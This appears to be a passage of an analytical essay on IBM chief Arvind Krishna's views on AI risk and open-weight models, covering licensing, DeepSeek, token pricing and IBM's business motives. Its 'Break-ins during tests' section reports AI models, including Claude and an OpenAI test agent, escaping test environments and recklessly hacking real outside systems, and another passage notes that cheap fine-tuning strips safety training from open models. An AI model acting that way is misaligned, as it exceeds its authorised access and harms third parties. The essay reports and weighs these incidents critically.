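The number of agents also matters. IBM has about 250,000 employees, so Krishna's ratio of ten digital workers to each employee would give it 2.5 million digital workers. If each did one task a day and one task in a million went badly wrong, IBM would have two or three serious failures a day, and its staff couldn't read everything the agents did. In the June 2026 interview, Krishna proposed having one model check another's work and pass doubtful cases to a person. That should catch many ordinary mistakes, but it works less well if both models miss the same kinds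 of errors.

### The harms he does expect

Krishna told Armitage in 2023 that fears about AI and national security were "well founded", and said terrorism, bioterrorism, cyberattacks and attacks on infrastructure were worth worrying about. He also worried about elections, because AI can tailor a false story to each voter. He said newspapers and television had rules against biased reporting, but these rules had not caught up with AI.

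None of this requires AGI, and by 2026 Krishna could cite Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, as an example. In the June interview he said that in IBM's tests Mythos had found nothing that other models couldn't find, but that it was much easier to use, so a person of average skill could now do what had taken an expert. He thought the number of countries able to mount serious cyberattacks might rise from three or four to a couple of dozen. IBM had responded with a $5 billion project to find and fix flaws in open-source software. It plans to charge for the fixes, which gives it a commercial reason to repeat the warning, but the warning is still sensible.

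Krishna became more specific about cyberattacks in 2026, but he does not appear to have publicly revised his views on takeover or AGI.

He also expects AI to displace 10 to 20% of jobs over the next decade, with outsourced office work hit hardest, according to Rediff's *IBM CEO On AI's Job Impact And India's Quantum Leap* (2026). He called this "a fairly large number" in Business Standard's *Company-sponsored visa movements set to decline sharply* (2026), though he thinks AI will also create new jobs.

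### Break-ins during tests

When Krishna talks about misuse, he means misuse by a person who wants to do harm. That doesn't cover the break-ins of 2026, when Claude and models from other companies got into outside systems during tests without anyone wanting them to.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed the first three of its four cases, which it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, a standard way to measure hacking skill, in which the model must break into another machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it online. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* describes how an OpenAI test agent had already escaped from its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face,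 a website that hosts AI models.

These incidents support only limited conclusions. The models were hacking because their testers had asked them to, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. There were three cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, thought the OpenAI case was mostly about poor containment, which security teams have known how to handle for decades. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled experiment.

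However, Anthropic wrote that the behaviour it most wanted to see, a model recognising a real target and stopping without being prompted, was the exception. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which covers all four cases, concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

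Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. A configuration mistake therefore can't explain every case.

These incidents are weak evidence that AI could take over. A model trying to do that would seek power for itself, hide its actions and resist being stopped, whereas in Anthropic's four cases Claude was recklessly trying to finish a task that people had given it. The incidents are still strong evidence that AI can do damage that neither its maker nor its user intended, and they show that telling a model it is in a simulation is a poor way to contain it. Krishna could reasonably say that today's models are unlikely to take over, but "ludicrous" is too strong when those models already ignore signs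 that they are attacking a real company.

### Amodei's 10 to 25% and Huang's zero

Armitage's article also reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of AI going "catastrophically wrong" at 10 to 25%. Amodei gave that figure in 2023 as a personal judgement and did not calculate it from data. It covered misuse, conflict between countries and social breakdown as well as models that go wrong by themselves, so Krishna could accept part of it without changing his mind about takeover. By 2026 Amodei was calling for the industry to slow the development of its most capable models.

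Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told CBS in September 2026 that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that Huang called such predictions irresponsible but considered concerns about AI safety legitimate. His claim covers only the next four years, so it hardly contradicts someone who fears a catastrophe in 2040. Even for four years, zero is hard to defend, since it leaves no room for being wrong. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, pointed out that a few weeks earlier Huang had said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control.

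All three men have money at stake. A slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales. Amodei's warnings make his products sound powerful, although the slowdown he wants would also hold back Anthropic. IBM benefits if customers decide that small models are good enough. Morgan said Krishna's doubts might be "sour grapes" about Nvidia's success, but thought he might equally be "the adult in the room".

Krishna's views are close to Huang's on takeover and closer to Amodei's on misuse. He has not given a probability of catastrophe that can be compared with theirs. His 0 to 1% estimate covers only the chance of reaching AGI with known methods.

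## Why does he favour open models, and what does IBM gain from them?

Krishna worries more about people misusing AI than about AI taking over, yet he wants companies to keep publishing models that anyone can download, including people who would misuse them. The third rule in his 2023 essay was to support open models and reject a licensing regime. He has kept that position since, though by 2026 he was defending open models mainly on price.

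### The case against licences

Altman had suggested licences for models above a threshold of capability when he testified to the Senate in May 2023. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that heard him, proposed that an independent body license developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To keep a licence, a developer would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report incidents.

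Krishna argued that licences risked "a form of regulatory capture", in which an agency ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. He thought licences would raise costs, hurt smaller companies and open-source developers, and "cement the market power of a few players". Instead, he wanted the government to fund the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power.

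The argument about costs is that licensing would burden small developers more than large ones. If a licence required $5 million of testing and paperwork, a company spending $1 billion on a model would hardly notice, but a university spending $1 million would give up. However, this depends on who needs a licence. Altman told the senators that he did not want to slow down small startups or open-source projects, and a high enough threshold would have exempted most of them, along with IBM's own small models.

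Krishna only hinted at a better argument. If a licence requires the developer to monitor how people use a model, or to withdraw it when something goes wrong, a developer who publishes the weights can't comply, because the copies are on other people's machines. Such a licence would amount to a ban on open-weight models above the threshold. Supporters of licensing could reply that they want licences for this reason.

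### The AI Alliance and Granite

In December 2023 IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development. It started with more than 50 members and collaborators, including NASA, several universities and the chip makers AMD and Intel. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic were not among them.

According to Fortune (2025), IBM released models from its Granite family under the Apache 2.0 licence in May 2024 and an updated version that October, but kept some other models closed. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Meta's Llama licence was stricter, requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

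Apache 2.0 also has a standard clause under which the developer gives no warranty and, as far as the law allows, owes users nothing for damage. This is in tension with Krishna's second rule, that creators should not be immune to liability. The clause can't stop a rejected loan applicant from suing IBM, because the applicant never accepted the licence. But a bank that downloaded Granite for free would have little claim against IBM if the model failed. Paying customers can get more, including the protection against copyright claims that IBM promised in 2023.

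### What DeepSeek proved

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at reasoning, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. According to Fortune, Krishna wrote on LinkedIn that DeepSeek had come up "without fail" in his conversations after IBM's results. On 4 February he published an op-ed, *IBM CEO: DeepSeek proved us right*.

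Krishna's first argument was about cost. He cited news reports that DeepSeek had trained its model on 2,000 Nvidia chips for around $6 million, although many people had assumed that a leading model required more than $1 billion. He added that IBM had cut the cost of running AI by up to 30 times by using models fitted to a particular purpose, and concluded that the future belonged to smaller, open-source models.

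DeepSeek is a good example of an open model, but its model isn't small. It has 671 billion parameters, over 80 times as many as IBM's 8-billion-parameter models. It is cheap to run because it uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token. The $6 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.6 million, and left out the earlier research and failed experiments.

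Krishna's second argument was that if America keeps AI "within a few players", leadership could pass to people with different values. This argument is incomplete, because Chinese developers can download open American models as easily as anyone else. It is most convincing if he means adoption, because a business that wants an open model will choose a Chinese one if no American one is good enough.

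That has largely happened. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many companies' models. In August 2026, 18 months after Krishna warned about ceding leadership, eight of OpenRouter's ten most used models by tokens had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because they like to compare models, but the result is still striking.

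Krishna also wrote that by 2026 a broad swath of society "shouldn't just be using AI", but building it. He was urging people to do this more than predicting that they would. So far only a fairly narrow part of society is building AI. Mozilla describes some good examples, such as a Māori broadcaster that builds its own speech models and a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its training data and code. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but developers are a small part of society, and most of them build on a model that someone else has trained. Open models also reached production, meaning real use by a business, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

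### Tokens at a tenth of the price

In 2026 Krishna talked less about values and more about what companies pay. According to SiliconANGLE's *Arvind Krishna AMA at IBM Think 2026* (2026), he told analysts at IBM's conference that May that foundation models would become a commodity, meaning a customer could replace one with another after some work. He advised large companies to keep two or three models available.

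A month later he told Masters of Scale that token prices were "going to go way up", because AI companies had to justify their investments. The two predictions are hard to reconcile, because if customers can easily switch, a company that raises its prices will lose them. Both could be right if closed models now sell below cost and open models gain customers when those prices rise, which may be what he expects.

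Prices have mostly fallen. According to Mozilla, the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold each year. But in August 2026 DeepSeek raised its price for output tokens by 2.3 to 4.6 times.

By October, Krishna was saying that open-weight models were 90% as good as frontier models and cost 10 to 25% as much per token, and asking why a company would pay ten times more. Developpez.com's *Les modèles d'IA ouvert sont aussi performants à 90 %* (2026) reported the remarks. His figures imply that frontier models cost between four and ten times as much, so "ten times" is the top of the range.

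Mozilla found a smaller discount on the best open models. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the leading open model was three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. It was two points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. Krishna may have been thinking of cheaper open models, though the cheapest are not usually 90% as good, or of companies that run a model on their own machines and pay no list price.

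A low price per token can also be misleading if the model makes more mistakes. Suppose a task costs $1 on a closed model that fails 5% of the time and 20 cents on an open model that fails 15% of the time. If each failure takes $15 worth of an employee's time to fix, the closed model costs $1.75 per task on average and the open one $2.45. The open model is cheaper only if fixing a failure costs less than $8. IBM accepts the general point. It published *The Price of AI Is Not the Cost of AI* (Bellio, 2026), which warns that the savings from a small model disappear if it needs extra corrections.

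### Will open models handle 80% of tokens?

In an interview with the Indian broadcaster NDTV in November 2026, Krishna forecast that open-weight models would process 80% of all tokens within three to five years, and large proprietary models the other 20%. He seemed to expect this in closer to three years, according to EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens* (2026).

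If open models produced 80% of tokens, OpenAI, Anthropic and their closed rivals could still get between half and 71% of the revenue. Suppose that out of every 100 tokens, the 20 from closed models sell for $1 each and the 80 from open models sell for 10 to 25 cents each, in line with Krishna's October figures. The closed models would earn $20 and the open ones between $8 and $20.

The forecast is also hard to reconcile with his January remarks at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said there that smaller, specialised models already made up nearly 95% of consumption, according to Free Press Journal's *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna Calls For India’s AI Sovereignty At Davos* (2026). If so, large models had about 5%, and large proprietary models would have to quadruple their share to reach 20%. He was presumably counting something other than tokens in January. OpenRouter's figures make 80% look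 plausible for customers who choose among many models, but they can't show what other customers will do.

### A $26 design and a $299 design

Krishna gave his most useful example in another Fortune op-ed, *IBM CEO: rationing AI is a slow way to lose*, on 5 November 2026. IBM had used an open-weight model to run 3,000 AI agents at once. One task was to design hardware for quantum error correction, which repairs the frequent errors in quantum computers. The open model produced a 52-fold speedup for $26 of computing, while a leading proprietary model produced a 204-fold speedup for $299.

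The proprietary model therefore cost 11.5 times as much and achieved 3.9 times the speedup. The open model gave more speedup per dollar, but a company building a chip needs one good design and cannot combine the speedups of four mediocre ones. The extra $273 is probably less than the company pays a chip engineer for a day. Krishna accepts this, and recommends the open model for exploring hundreds of early candidates and the proprietary model for finishing the chip.

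With 300 candidates, the open model would cost $7,800 and the proprietary one $89,700. Krishna's approach adds one final run on the proprietary model to the open model's work, for a total of $8,099, about 91% less than using the proprietary model throughout. This works if the cheaper model identifies the promising candidates. If it discards the design that the better model would have improved most, the company may never find out. The figures also come from one task in IBM's own test, so the ratio could be very different for other work, such as customer service.

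Much of the op-ed is about savings that don't depend on open weights. Krishna wrote that AI agents read about 600 words for every word they write, and mostly reread the same documents. Caching, or storing what the model has already processed, avoids much of that work. With caching and other improvements, IBM's hardware handled seven times as much work. IBM used llm-d, an open-source software project it founded in 2025 with Google Cloud, CoreWeave, Nvidia and IBM's subsidiary Red Hat, according to IBM's *llm-d 1.0 Advances Open, Cost-Efficient AI Inference for Production Scale* (2026).

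Krishna acknowledged that closed suppliers now give discounts for cached text too, but replied that a supplier can change its discount, whereas a company that runs the model itself keeps the saving. When DeepSeek raised its price, for example, its customers could take the same weights to another host or run them on their own hardware, which customers of a closed model cannot do.

### Three months behind

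Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open models trail proprietary ones. For each open model, he found the first public proprietary model that scored at least as high on an index combining many tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

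The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, so Kimi had 92% of its score, which is close to Krishna's "90% as good". The match is mostly a coincidence, because a model with 92% of the points does not do 92% of the work. Mozilla's comparison on expert office work is easier to interpret. Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. On finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%, a gap that should concern a business with long contracts to read.

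Open models do not seem to be steadily closing the gap with closed ones. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. Mozilla puts the usual lag at about four months. This supports Krishna's position for work that hardly changes, such as sorting invoices, because a model as good as the best from a few months earlier is good enough.

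Krishna told NDTV that China led in open-weight models by about six months. Raschka's figures show a gap of about three months between the leading Chinese and American models, but Amazon released Ergo only on 1 December, so Krishna may well have been right when he spoke.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The main objection to open weights is about safety. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't block users, add filters or switch the model off on other people's copies, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. Users can also remove the refusals a model was trained to give. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this to a Meta model for less than $200.

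Biden's 2023 executive order told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study open-weight models. When NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, its head, Alan Davidson, said open weights could spread innovation, but "that same accessibility also poses serious risks". NTIA received 332 comments. Its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act, but not restrict open weights yet.

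Krishna's closest reply was in his statement on Biden's order, where he wrote that "the best way to address potential AI safety concerns is through open innovation". Outside researchers can study an open model more closely, and many safety methods started that way. But publishing a fix for a flaw works less well with open models than with open-source software. Most software users want to install the fix, whereas a criminal who is using a model to write malicious code has no reason to install a safer version.

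A developer can try to limit misuse by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This is harder to undo than a trained refusal, because users would have to teach the model what it never learned. But a model that is very good at programming may still work out some attacks.

Misuse is a problem for Krishna's case, given his own warning that Anthropic's Mythos makes expert hacking easy. If open models trail closed ones by three or four months, restricting access to a model like Mythos delays misuse by about that long. He could answer that defenders should use the time to fix their software, which is the purpose of IBM's $5 billion project, and that they also benefit from open models they can run on private code. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks but much weaker for bioterrorism, which he has also called a well-founded worry, because three months is too short to make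 people immune to a new pathogen.

American policy has so far matched his position. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote in Mozilla's introduction that in summer 2026 Washington "debated a ban and declined it". IBM had already opposed export controls on model weights in its March 2025 submission to the White House.

### Free models, paid software

IBM makes money when companies run open models, whoever built them. According to the note under Krishna's name in the November op-ed, IBM "sells the AI operating layer this piece describes", including watsonx and Red Hat. This layer connects models to a company's data, assigns each job to a model, limits what agents may do and keeps records for regulators. When analysts asked Krishna which number would prove that IBM's AI strategy was working, he answered "software growth", according to SiliconANGLE.

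A company often gains when a product its customers use alongside its own gets cheaper. If a bank has $10 million for an AI project and spends $8 million of it on the model, IBM can compete for only the remaining $2 million. If the bank uses an open model that costs $1 million, IBM can compete for $9 million. IBM followed similar logic around 2001, when it committed $1 billion to Linux, a free operating system, while selling the servers and consulting that went with it.

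The strategy seems to be working. According to Kovar (2026), in *IBM’s Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off*, Krishna told analysts in October 2026 that growth in Red Hat's bookings had returned to the high teens, and that the advantage would go to companies that operate AI well rather than those that deploy more models. Mozilla's survey suggests that there is demand for help with operating AI. It attributes the lower production rate of open models to a lack of tools, which IBM sells, rather than to the models' abilities.

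None of this makes Krishna's price comparison wrong, and he did publish a test in which the closed model produced the better design. But he has an obvious reason to quote the largest discount and say little about misuse. IBM also works with closed models. In June 2026 it announced a cyber defence project with OpenAI, listed in IBM's *Artificial intelligence news*. Above all, IBM needs customers to be able to switch between models. Open weights make that much easier, while a ban on them would leave IBM's customers more dependent on companies that could sell them both the model and the software around it.
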